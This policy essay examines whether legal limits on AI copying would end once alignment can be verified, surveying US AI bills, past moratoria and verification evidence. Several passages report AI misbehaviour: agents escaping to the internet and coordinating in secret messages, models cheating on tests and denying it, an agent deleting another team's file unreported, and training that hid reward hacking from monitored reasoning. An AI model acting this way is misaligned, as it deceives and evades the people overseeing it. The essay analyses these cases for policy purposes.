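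Few voters would feel the burden of limits on AI copying as they felt the burden of lockdown, unless they came to depend on AI for medical care or paid work and noticed a shortage. They might then demand more copies, but that would help digital minds only if voters wanted the same kind of copying that digital minds did.

A legislature can, however, write graded steps and short terms into the law without any pressure from digital minds. It would have to do so at the start, when fear of misaligned systems would probably be highest.

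## How AI restrictions provide for their own end

Most recent American proposals to restrict AI would keep the restriction in force until somebody acted to end it. One exception is a seven-year testing programme that Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed in September 2025. The following month the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many others called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced a bill to halt construction of AI data centres. He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced another to ban superintelligence, and Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced one against self-improving AI. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published the newest proposal, the *AI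 Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026.

None of these proposals is law.

| Proposal | What it restricts | What ends the restriction | Who decides | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | Nobody named | It continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | Only repeal | Congress and the president | It continues |
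| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing the most advanced AI | A new department is fully staffed and has set rules | The officials who staff and run the department | It continues |
| Human Control Over AI Act | AI that improves itself or changes its own controls | Federal guardrails, then approval of the activity | A new agency | It continues |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres | New laws that meet listed conditions and expressly end the halt | Congress and the president | It continues |
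| Risk Evaluation Act | Deploying advanced AI without joining a testing programme | Seven years pass | Congress, if it wants to renew | The programme lapses |
| AI Threat Prevention Act | Using or deploying untested AI, and the most dangerous systems altogether | Safety testing, for systems it does not ban; its summary gives no end date | Independent testers carry out the tests | Untested systems stay barred |

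### A pause until a department is ready

The superintelligence bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations in total, a level leading models first passed in 2023. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

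The federal government could meet this condition by itself, without anyone having to verify that any AI system was aligned. But few government departments are fully staffed. A president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts empty, and one who wanted it to end could quickly appoint people who favoured weak rules. The department could also be slow to set its rules, as officials were during the gain-of-function pause of 2014.

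Ending the pause might also change less than it seems to, because the bill permanently bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says these traits include a system's capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Reason reports that the first of the six traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill that today's models can already automate such research. If they are right, many of the systems covered by the pause would still be illegal after it ended.

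The new department would also "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing restricted AIs so that society can restore and compensate them later. If a superintelligence were a digital mind, destroying it would rule this out.

Some critics accept the temporary part of the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says a pause of several years may be necessary, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. With Democrats taking control in January 2027, Casar has suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.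 In an interview that Reason cites, he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that such development should not go ahead unchecked "until we have better control on the situation". If a law used that wording, whoever applied it would have almost complete discretion over when the ban ended.

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would also ban models that recursively improve themselves or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal guardrails existed and an agency had approved the activity (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). The agency could therefore allow a well-understood kind of self-improvement and keep the ban on the rest, much as the committee that relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA did. Unlike that committee, Khanna's agency does not exist yet, and a delay in creating it would prolong the ban on everything.

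### Scientific consensus and public buy-in

The October 2025 statement asks for a ban that governments would not lift until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The public would also have to give the project strong support. No institution would judge whether these conditions had been met, and the statement gives no measure of either. A minority of respected scientists could probably prevent a broad consensus for many years, whether or not they were right.

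The two conditions could also be met at very different times. Researchers might agree that they could build superintelligence safely while most people still did not want it. Bostrom and Shulman expect such a gap between experts and the public. Or public support might come first, if people wanted new medicines badly enough to accept a risk that scientists still thought too high.

The signatories can reply that they wrote a short public appeal and that a legislature would work out the details. They also have a good reason to set a strict condition for ending the ban, since a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to undo. They are more open about their aims than many supporters of the whaling moratorium were at first. Anyone who supports the superintelligence statement knows from the start that public opinion could keep the ban in place after the scientists were satisfied.

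An earlier open letter, in March 2023, asked AI companies to pause for "at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter set no maximum length. The pause never happened, so nobody had to decide when it should end.

### A halt that only Congress can end

Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* (Noor) reports that supporters wanted time to create strong federal guardrails. Swiss politicians have also extended their ban on genetically modified crops to gain time for new legislation.

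The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that "ensure" a list of results. The federal government would have to approve AI products before release. Policies would have to give workers a share of the gains from AI and prevent it from displacing them. New data centres could not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would need the power to reject them. A law can require some of these things, but it can hardly ensure that AI never displaces a worker.

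In practice, the list of conditions could not bind a later Congress. The bill also requires the new laws to expressly end the halt, but any Congress could pass one that did so without meeting the other conditions. The halt is therefore much like an ordinary permanent law.

The bill requires the energy secretary to publish quarterly reports on each data centre's water use, noise and wages, among other things. The reports would help Congress judge some of the conditions about workers and the environment, but they would not cover whether AI systems were becoming safer.

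The bill would also ban exports of chips for use in AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. This ban would end country by country and could continue after Congress had allowed construction at home.

A halt on data centres would limit AI copying indirectly. Owners could keep running their existing chips but could not build new centres or upgrade old ones. Better software would still let them run more copies on the same hardware.

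### Seven years of testing

Hawley and Blumenthal's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and hand over their code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer could take part, get a very bad result and still release the system.

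The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results, within 360 days of the bill becoming law, and update it at least once a year. Congress would have several years of evidence before it voted on renewal, unlike most members when they renewed Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act. But the testing would be classified, and the bill does not require the secretary to publish the plan, so the public might again learn very little.

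Under this plan, the bill also prepares for normalisation from its first year. The temporary programme is meant to show what a permanent system should look like, including possible licensing rules. This is a reasonable way to learn about a new danger, but at the expiry date Congress would probably replace one set of rules with another rather than leave AI companies unregulated.

The wording does not make clear what would lapse. The expiry clause applies to the programme, but the ban on deploying AI without taking part in it is in a different section with no end date. A court would probably decide that nobody can be required to join a programme that no longer exists. A drafter could avoid the question by giving both the same end date.

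Legislators might also renew the programme for reasons other than safety. In the official text from the U.S. Congress, the bill's definition of an "adverse AI incident" covers systems that escape control or deceive their operators, but it also includes serious damage to civil liberties, competition and labour markets. Even after alignment had been verified, supporters could argue for renewal because people were still losing their jobs to AI.

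### Self-replication in the bills

The Risk Evaluation Act would require the energy secretary's plan to analyse self-replication, among other capabilities, but would not forbid it. The superintelligence statement and the Data Center Moratorium Act do not mention self-replication, and neither do the published summaries of the other three proposals in the table. Khanna's bill would add related controls to stop models from escaping laboratories and roaming the internet.

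Some other proposals are more direct. In March 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended a moratorium on future AI systems that might escape human control, including those able to replicate themselves. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes an American regulator that would prohibit dangerous capabilities including "unauthorised replication", which leaves room for approved copying. The group also drafted a British bill against superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, but the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. Representative Brad Sherman's bill would fund research on preventing self-replication and self-preservation in AI systems, according to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, but it would not restrict anything.

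A rule against self-replication would not address some of the danger that worries the bills' sponsors. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a way onto the internet. The agents had sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. If OpenAI had started all those agents itself, a general copy limit might have reduced their number, but a ban on self-replication would not have.

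The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill that two Democrats and a Republican in the House released in December, might allow a limit on AI copying. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, set bounds on how fast a company's AI capabilities grow or on the "inputs" it uses to develop frontier models. AI agents now do part of this work, so the centre could perhaps treat their number as an input. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill the strongest of three new federal ones. It criticises the 18 months that most of the bill's measures would take to come into effect, but does not discuss when any of them should end.

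No law in force appears to limit AI copying as such. Congress has passed laws against particular uses of AI, such as the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent (listed in the law firm Steptoe's tracker, 2026). The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions models that make copies of themselves in an introductory passage on possible risks. It requires the providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks, but sets no limit on the number of copies. Copyright and licence terms can stop outsiders from copying a company's model, but the company can run as many instances as it likes.

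### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have gone further than the federal bills by passing AI laws with no provision for ending them. Idaho enacted a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. Tony Rost, who wrote the article and directs the organisation The Harder Problem, counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying that AI can have consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Rost finds that none of these laws and bills has a sunset clause, a procedure for reviewing new scientific evidence, or a distinction between today's AI and later systems.

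The sponsors gave various reasons. Oklahoma's wanted to stop companies from shifting blame for accidents onto their software, and Utah's reportedly feared that people would use personhood as a weapon. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor replied that humans bear the image of God. In Washington State, a legislator introduced a bill in response to voters in the city of Everett, who had given legal rights to a river. AI was only one of the nonhuman things the bill denied legal status, along with others such as weather and astronomical objects.

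The concern about liability is reasonable, since a company could try to avoid paying for harm by claiming its AI system was responsible. But a legislature could address this by making the company liable, without declaring that AI can never be conscious. New evidence could not answer the Ohio sponsor's religious objection, so a scientific review would probably not change his mind.

Rost proposes a ten-year sunset, so that legislators would have to vote again as the science developed. At a minimum, he would require them to review the law if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the understanding of AI's mental states had changed materially. Scientists outside the state's control would then make the first judgement. But legislators could review the law and still keep it, much as the whaling commission only had to "consider" new catch limits.

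Rost cites the PATRIOT Act and FISA as precedents for a sunset, but Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary sections permanent. A legislature that had voted 94–2 for a law would probably renew it easily. A lapse would also have only modest effects, since it would let courts and legislators consider whether an AI system should be a legal person but would not make it one.

Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. In a survey he cites, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. On those figures, the state laws are more likely than not to be right for some years, and a legislature could repeal its law at any time. His stronger argument is that nothing in the laws requires legislators to review them if the laws turn out to be wrong.

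A law of this kind could also help a copy limit last, because a digital mind could not challenge the limit in court even if scientists came to think it was conscious.

### Pauses that companies ended themselves

Before any of these bills, AI companies had promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause the scaling of its models or delay their release if they became too capable for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reports that Sanders quoted such promises in an August 2026 letter to the companies, and that OpenAI had just slowed the release of its Astra model.

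On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes OpenAI made. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

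These pauses ended quickly because OpenAI was responding to particular faults that its engineers could try to fix, and it lost ground to its competitors with every day of delay. It also didn't need anyone else's permission to resume.

But a company with so much to gain from resuming may resume too early. OpenAI judged for itself whether its new safeguards were good enough, and outsiders had little time to examine them during the 11-day pause. It also didn't need to verify that its models were aligned, since it could restart once it thought it had contained them. The pause is therefore better evidence that a company can resume than that it will resume at the right time.

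In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. People could test the model during the wait. If the wait ended automatically, no official would have to risk blame by declaring the model safe. Officials who found a danger could block risky training under a separate power that Amodei also wants the government to have.

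The short wait would temporarily limit what companies do with their copies, without permanently limiting how many they make. A new wait would apply to each much stronger model. If such models arrived every three months, 90-day waits would restrict companies almost continuously, even though each wait ended on schedule. Whether 90 days is enough depends on how long testers need to find a hidden fault, which nobody knows.

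### Bans on creating conscious AI

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a much longer moratorium, a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His reason is also different: he fears that people could create enormous suffering before they understood what they were doing. Copying one suffering system a million times might multiply the suffering as well.

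Metzinger's proposed ban combines a 2050 end date with a research programme. As scientists learned which systems could suffer, governments would replace the general ban with more precise rules. They could end it before 2050 or extend it, depending on the findings. Switzerland's crop ban also had a fixed term and a research programme, but it stayed in force after the research produced reassuring results. Metzinger's ban might be easier to narrow if researchers could show that a whole class of AI systems could not suffer, but they would first need a theory of consciousness that most of them accepted.

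The words "knowingly risks" could also discourage companies from investigating whether their systems might be conscious. A company that never investigated could say it had taken no known risk, while a company that published worrying results might have to stop. A ban would work better if it required companies to investigate.

*Futures with Digital Minds* asked its experts about a ban on creating digital minds that would end earlier, in 2040. The survey's 67 participants gave a median chance of 20 per cent that somebody would create a digital mind by 2030, rising to 65 per cent by 2100. These figures imply a substantial chance that digital minds would exist before the ban was due to end, either because somebody had broken it or because governments had adopted it too late. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether existing digital minds could keep running and whether anyone could copy them,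 since the 2040 end date would not settle either question.

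## Would a copy limit end once alignment could be verified?

The argument for expecting a copy limit to outlast its purpose runs as follows:

1. Restrictions tend to outlast their reasons when they continue by default, when those they restrict have no political voice, and when those who gain from them judge whether they should end.
2. A copy limit would have all three features.
3. A copy limit would therefore probably stay in force after people could verify alignment, unless its drafters designed it to end.

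The first premise is a generalisation from history, and the second is a prediction about laws that nobody has passed. The conclusion is only a claim about what is probable, so a few counterexamples don't refute it, but the three features must make a real difference to whether temporary limits end.

### How well past restrictions fit

| Restriction | If nobody acts | Voice of those restricted | Who judges its end | Outcome |
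|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland's Special Powers Act, from 1933 | It continues | A permanent minority in parliament | The majority and its ministers | Lasted until 1973 |
| Whaling moratorium | It continues | Whaling countries vote, but fall short of three-quarters | Member governments, most with no whaling industry | Still in force |
| US emergency over Iran | It lapses each year | Mostly foreigners with no vote | The president, who holds the powers | In force since 1979 |
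| Swiss ban on GM crops | It lapses on a set date | Farmers can vote and lobby, but few want the crops | Parliament | Extended five times |
| Britain's 28-day detention | It lapses each year | Suspects with very little influence | Parliament, under a new government that disliked the power | Lapsed in 2011 |
| Halt on recombinant DNA research | It continues | Respected scientists | Mostly the same scientists | Ended in seven months |

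Whether a restriction expired by default mattered less in these cases than the first premise implies. The DNA halt had no end date and was over within a year, while the Swiss ban and the Iran emergency would have lapsed without renewal but were renewed each time. An expiry date helped end a restriction when the people in power already wanted it gone, as in Britain in 2011, or when they could not agree on renewing it.

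Political voice mattered more, but it didn't guarantee that a limit would end. Japan could vote and bargain in the whaling commission for decades, but it eventually left with the moratorium still in place. Voice seems to work when a limit burdens most voters, as lockdown did, or when the people it burdens are close to those who decide.

The third feature fits best, though the premise would be more accurate if it referred to judges who lose nothing from the restriction. Most governments that support the whaling ban gain little from it, and California's Energy Commission made no profit from the reactor ban, but they lost nothing by leaving the bans in place. Where a restriction ended quickly, the people judging it were usually held back by it themselves, like the biologists at Asilomar or OpenAI when it paused its own training.

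Only the whaling and Swiss cases come close to showing what would happen if alignment were verified. In both, scientists produced much of the reassurance that officials had said they were waiting for, but the restriction stayed. Two cases can't support a precise probability, and in both many people disliked the activity itself, whatever its risks.

The second premise is only partly true. Under most current American proposals to restrict AI, the restrictions would continue by default, and a digital mind could neither vote nor sue. But AI companies can lobby and sue a great deal, so the premise holds only for copying that an AI system might choose, not for copying that its owner might choose. Among those judging whether alignment had been verified, agency staff would owe their jobs to the limit, and legislators would fear blame for an accident. Neither group would share in what a digital mind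 lost by being unable to reproduce.

### What a test result can establish

The argument also treats verification as a single event, when in fact evidence of alignment comes in degrees. Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of aligned systems and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. What a pass means depends on the prior probability, which is how likely a system was to be aligned before anyone tested it. For 1,000 systems:

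| | If 90% are aligned | If 10% are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems that pass | 855 of 900 | 95 of 100 |
| Misaligned systems that pass | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 |
| Share of passing systems that are aligned | 98.8% | 51.4% |

In each case a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by 9.5, which is 95 per cent divided by 10 per cent. Nobody knows the right prior for advanced AI systems, so two members of a review body could accept the same test and result, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether to lift the limit.

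A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. Passing both would then raise the pessimist's 10 per cent to about 91 per cent. But a misaligned system that passed the first test because it recognised it was being observed would probably recognise the second test too, in which case the second pass would add almost nothing.

Researchers would also struggle to establish the 10 per cent figure. To measure how many misaligned systems pass, they need systems they already know are misaligned. They can train some on purpose, but a planted fault may be easier to find than an accidental one. If half of misaligned systems actually passed, a single pass would raise the pessimist's estimate from 10 per cent to only about 17 per cent.

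### How far verification has come

Most of the available evidence concerns reward hacking, in which an AI system exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task properly. This is only one part of alignment, but researchers can count instances of it. In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking test of 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

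OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, the lowest rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest. Low rates are a real achievement, and Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. But at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a model would still cheat on about 8,000 of every million tasks of the same kind, and a company running many copies could reach a million tasks quickly.

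It is also unclear what this kind of cheating reveals about a system's aims. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model is likely to be more dangerous when the stakes are higher. That is plausible, but a model that doesn't cheat on small tasks isn't necessarily safe. A misaligned system might behave well on them because cheating would gain it little and could expose it.

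The measured rate of cheating depends heavily on how carefully people look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Cheating accounted for 37.1 per cent of passes under ordinary instructions. Earlier audits of such tasks found it in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. The audits covered different models and counted different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a regulator who had relied on the 0.3 per cent figure would have badly misjudged the problem. Stern warnings reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, though they made four models cheat more.

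Asking models directly does little to verify their alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). AISI used another AI model to find the cheating by reading each system's reasoning and actions. This monitor can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI also warned that more capable models could find ways to cheat that are harder to detect.

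Some apparent cheating may be a misunderstanding. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra to show its ability at chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts and did not disclose it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" that ruled out outside help, Astra did not use the program in any of five attempts. A strict examiner would still object that Astra hid what it did in the first 20. But if a paragraph of instructions can change the results this much, supporters and opponents of a copy limit will both argue about the wording of the tests.

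Google's results are mixed too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also describes a small training run, separate from its products, that put pressure on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, while talk of hacking in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

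Anyone judging that model by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving while its behaviour got worse. A legal test could mislead people in the same way. If a company needs a pass before it can run more copies, it has a strong reason to train its systems to do well on whatever the test examines. That training may make both misaligned and aligned systems more likely to pass.

Ending a copy limit safely would depend on showing how a capable system would behave if it had much to gain and expected nobody to notice. Developers can't show this yet, though they can compare how often models misbehave in situations that somebody has thought to test.

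### New models and old certificates

One advantage of verifying AIs rather than people is that a regulator would not have to examine each copy. Exact copies have the same weights, so evidence about one applies to the others unless somebody retrains them or puts them to a very different use.

But companies replace their models quickly, and evidence about one model does not transfer well to the next. Gray Swan lists five models from Google and OpenAI dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Two of the Google models, dated six days apart, cheated in 18.6 and 8.0 per cent of runs.

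Regulators work more slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the first Covid vaccine in the United States. The drug regulator held the key meeting on emergency approval almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' public notice. An AI regulator that needed a month for each model would have fallen several models behind in that November week. The limit might then keep ending for older systems while always applying to the newest, which customers want most. An older digital mind might be better off, since it could copy itself while its successors waited.

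New tests can also reopen a question that seemed settled. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because no test for that ability existed yet. If a regulator had certified the model by reading its reasoning, the certification would have been less reliable than it seemed, and Google might have been running millions of copies by the time anyone found out.

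### Companies with an interest in repeal

AI companies earn money from the copies they run, so they would fight a general copy limit, which is a good reason to doubt that it would last for decades after alignment could be verified. In the 1970s, a few hundred biologists with much less money helped get most of the rules on their research relaxed within eight years.

Companies would push to lift the limit before alignment could be verified, though, much as several states ended their reactor bans to meet demand for electricity before the country had a permanent site for nuclear waste. Companies would not need to get the whole law repealed, because an exemption for licensed operators would give them most of what they wanted and face less opposition.

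### Reasons that would survive verification

Some limits on copying could be right even if every AI system were aligned. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need different rules on reproduction because they are easy to copy, even if they have the same moral status as people. They suggest that copies produced by illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, so that nobody has a reason to produce them. They also list involuntary copying, along with imprisonment and murder, among the wrongs that someone could commit unseen against a digital mind inside a computer. A rule against copying a mind without its consent would be worth keeping permanently, whatever the evidence showed about its alignment.

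So a lasting limit is not always a failure. The argument from persistence is against a general limit that stays in force for a new reason nobody had to defend in a vote. Narrower laws on voting or consent could replace it. Supporters of the general limit may answer that such laws could take years to pass and that copies would multiply in the meantime. That justifies preparing the laws early, but not keeping the general limit indefinitely.

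### Whether ending early would be worse

Ending a copy limit too late delays benefits and may wrong some digital minds, but ending it too early could release systems that nobody can recall. Even people who care a great deal about digital minds might therefore prefer a limit that lasts too long to one that ends too soon.

A rough calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose that letting a misaligned system copy freely would do 100 times as much harm as restricting an aligned system for a year, and that after a year researchers would know whether the system was aligned. If *p* is the chance that it is misaligned, ending the limit now is better only if 100*p* is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* must be below about 1 per cent. In the earlier example, a system that passed the test still had a 1.2 per cent chance of being misaligned, even on the optimist's prior, so the optimist should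 wait.

But if the limit would in practice last another ten years, the loss from waiting is ten times as large. The right-hand side becomes 10(1 − *p*), the threshold rises to about 9 per cent, and the optimist should end the limit now. A limit's tendency to persist is therefore a reason to accept a somewhat greater risk in ending it. Both calculations also assume that the wait produces an answer, but if nobody is doing the research, waiting only postpones the same choice.

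Someone who fears human extinction would consider the harm far more than 100 times as bad as a year's delay, and no foreseeable test could meet the standard that follows from this. This position is coherent, but it amounts to supporting a limit with no expected end. People who hold it should say so, and should not promise digital minds or anyone else that verification will end the limit.

### If AI systems have no interests

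If no AI system ever has interests of its own, a copy limit that lasts too long would not wrong any AI system. This would not change the prediction that the limit would last too long, which is about how laws behave. The limit would instead harm people who went without the services that more copies could have provided, a more ordinary harm like that of any outdated regulation.

It is reasonable to doubt that AI systems have interests, but that doubt may become less reasonable while the law is still in force. According to Bostrom and Shulman, many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are compatible with some existing systems having both to a small degree. Others think this is much less likely. A limit passed in 2027 and still in force in 2040 would apply to systems that nobody has designed yet, and testing their alignment would not show whether they could suffer or want anything.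 Lawmakers can reasonably give the interests of present systems little weight, but they have less reason to assume that no later system will have any.

### Exemptions for owners, limits for AIs

Legislators might end the limit on how many instances companies can run but still forbid AI systems to copy themselves on their own initiative. On present evidence, this is more likely than full repeal or a lasting general limit. It would satisfy the companies, which have the most influence, and hardly burden them. It would also suit evaluators such as Liu and colleagues, who test for self-replication separately, using escape scenarios to check for uncontrolled spread and behaviour aimed at survival.

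Until alignment can be verified, it is partly justified to treat instances a company starts differently from copies a system makes of itself. A company normally knows where the instances it starts are running and can switch them off. If a system copies itself to other machines, there may be nobody who can find the copies and switch them off. But a ban on self-replication doesn't prevent a company from starting misaligned instances itself, so exempting company-started instances would remove much of the limit's protection before alignment had been verified.

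The justification for a copy limit would be weaker once alignment could be verified. An aligned system could ask permission, register its copies and accept a cap on their number, much as a company would. But hardly anyone with influence would still be pressing to end the limit, because the companies would already have what they wanted. Imported GM feed similarly made it easier for Switzerland to keep its ban on growing GM crops.

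Companies might even defend the ban, because a system that copies itself also copies its developer's property, and if it could sell its services independently it would compete with its owner. Bostrom and Shulman allow that there might need to be some restriction on AI instances selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, since companies would otherwise have less reason to invest in training. This concern is legitimate but commercial, and it could keep a safety rule in force long after the safety problem had gone.

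One reply is that the ban would frustrate nobody, because companies would train their systems not to want copies of their own. Bostrom and Shulman agree that giving an AI particular motives is not generally wrong, though they distrust engineered consent. Owners would also decide which systems to copy and would mostly choose compliant ones, so a system that never asked for successors could have a million while one that asked might have none. If a legislature later surveyed digital minds on whether the ban should end, nearly all the answers would come from systems that owners had copied because those systems didn't mind the ban.

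## Triggers, review bodies and expiry rules for a copy limit

A legislature that wants a copy limit to be temporary has to decide what evidence should end it, who will judge that evidence and what happens if nobody acts. A mistake in any of these choices can keep the limit in place after the danger has gone or end it while the danger remains.

### Testable triggers

The essay *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* sorts possible conditions for ending a ban on creating digital minds into four classes. Risk-reduction conditions require some danger to fall to a suitably low level. Technological conditions require an advance, such as aligned AI or tools that reliably monitor a digital mind's welfare. Epistemic conditions require knowledge, such as which systems are digital minds and what their interests are. Societal conditions include democratic support and institutions able to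 protect digital minds. The essay does not choose among them, and notes that a condition can be sound in theory but too hard to specify for governments to use.

A copy limit restricts something different, but each class has a version that officials could test:

| Class | Possible test for a copy limit | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | Security teams find and stop hidden test copies in almost every drill | Real copies may be harder to find |
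| Technology | A capable model withstands an open, paid contest to make it misbehave | The model may recognise the contest as a test |
| Knowledge | Three-quarters of a panel chosen in advance judge the systems aligned, two years running | Whoever picks the panel can influence the answer |
| Society | Separate laws on voting, welfare and consent are in force | The legislature may never pass them |

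Drills would show whether the authorities can cope with misaligned systems, which is the condition Bostrom and Shulman attach to their critical period, but they would need many trials. If no test copy escapes in *n* independent trials, officials can be 95 per cent confident that the true escape rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one copy in 1,000 would escape therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Even at that rate, 10,000 copies would escape if ten million tried.

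Counting real accidents would take fewer resources, but someone who wants to keep a limit could cause accidents on purpose, as Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A period without accidents would also be weak evidence of safety, as it was for recombinant DNA.

For the technology test, Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected AI system. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but in a contest open to anyone, several people did so within five days. A review body that relied on the first result would have certified the system too early. The testers were also looking for ways people could misuse the system, which is a different problem from misalignment.

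A panel would provide a measure of expert agreement, which the 2025 superintelligence statement lacks, but the question it answers must be chosen carefully. Finke considers asking a council how likely a catastrophe is with and without the restrictions. Governments might reject the answer because they weighed factors such as unemployment differently from the council. The panel could avoid some of this disagreement by answering a narrower question, such as whether anyone has built a model of a given ability whose outputs researchers can fully explain. Someone could still fill the panel with people who share their views, so the law should set how members are chosen before anyone knows which outcome those members favor.

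Societal conditions are the least suitable trigger for ending a copy limit, because the legislature would be waiting for itself to act. It could pass the laws on voting and welfare separately and leave them out of the trigger. Still, the way the limit ends should fit whatever comes next, as the essay argues. *Three kinds of digital minds governance* distinguishes preventing digital minds from protecting them and from integrating them into society. If protection is to replace a copy limit, somebody has to be ready to enforce it on the day the limit ends.

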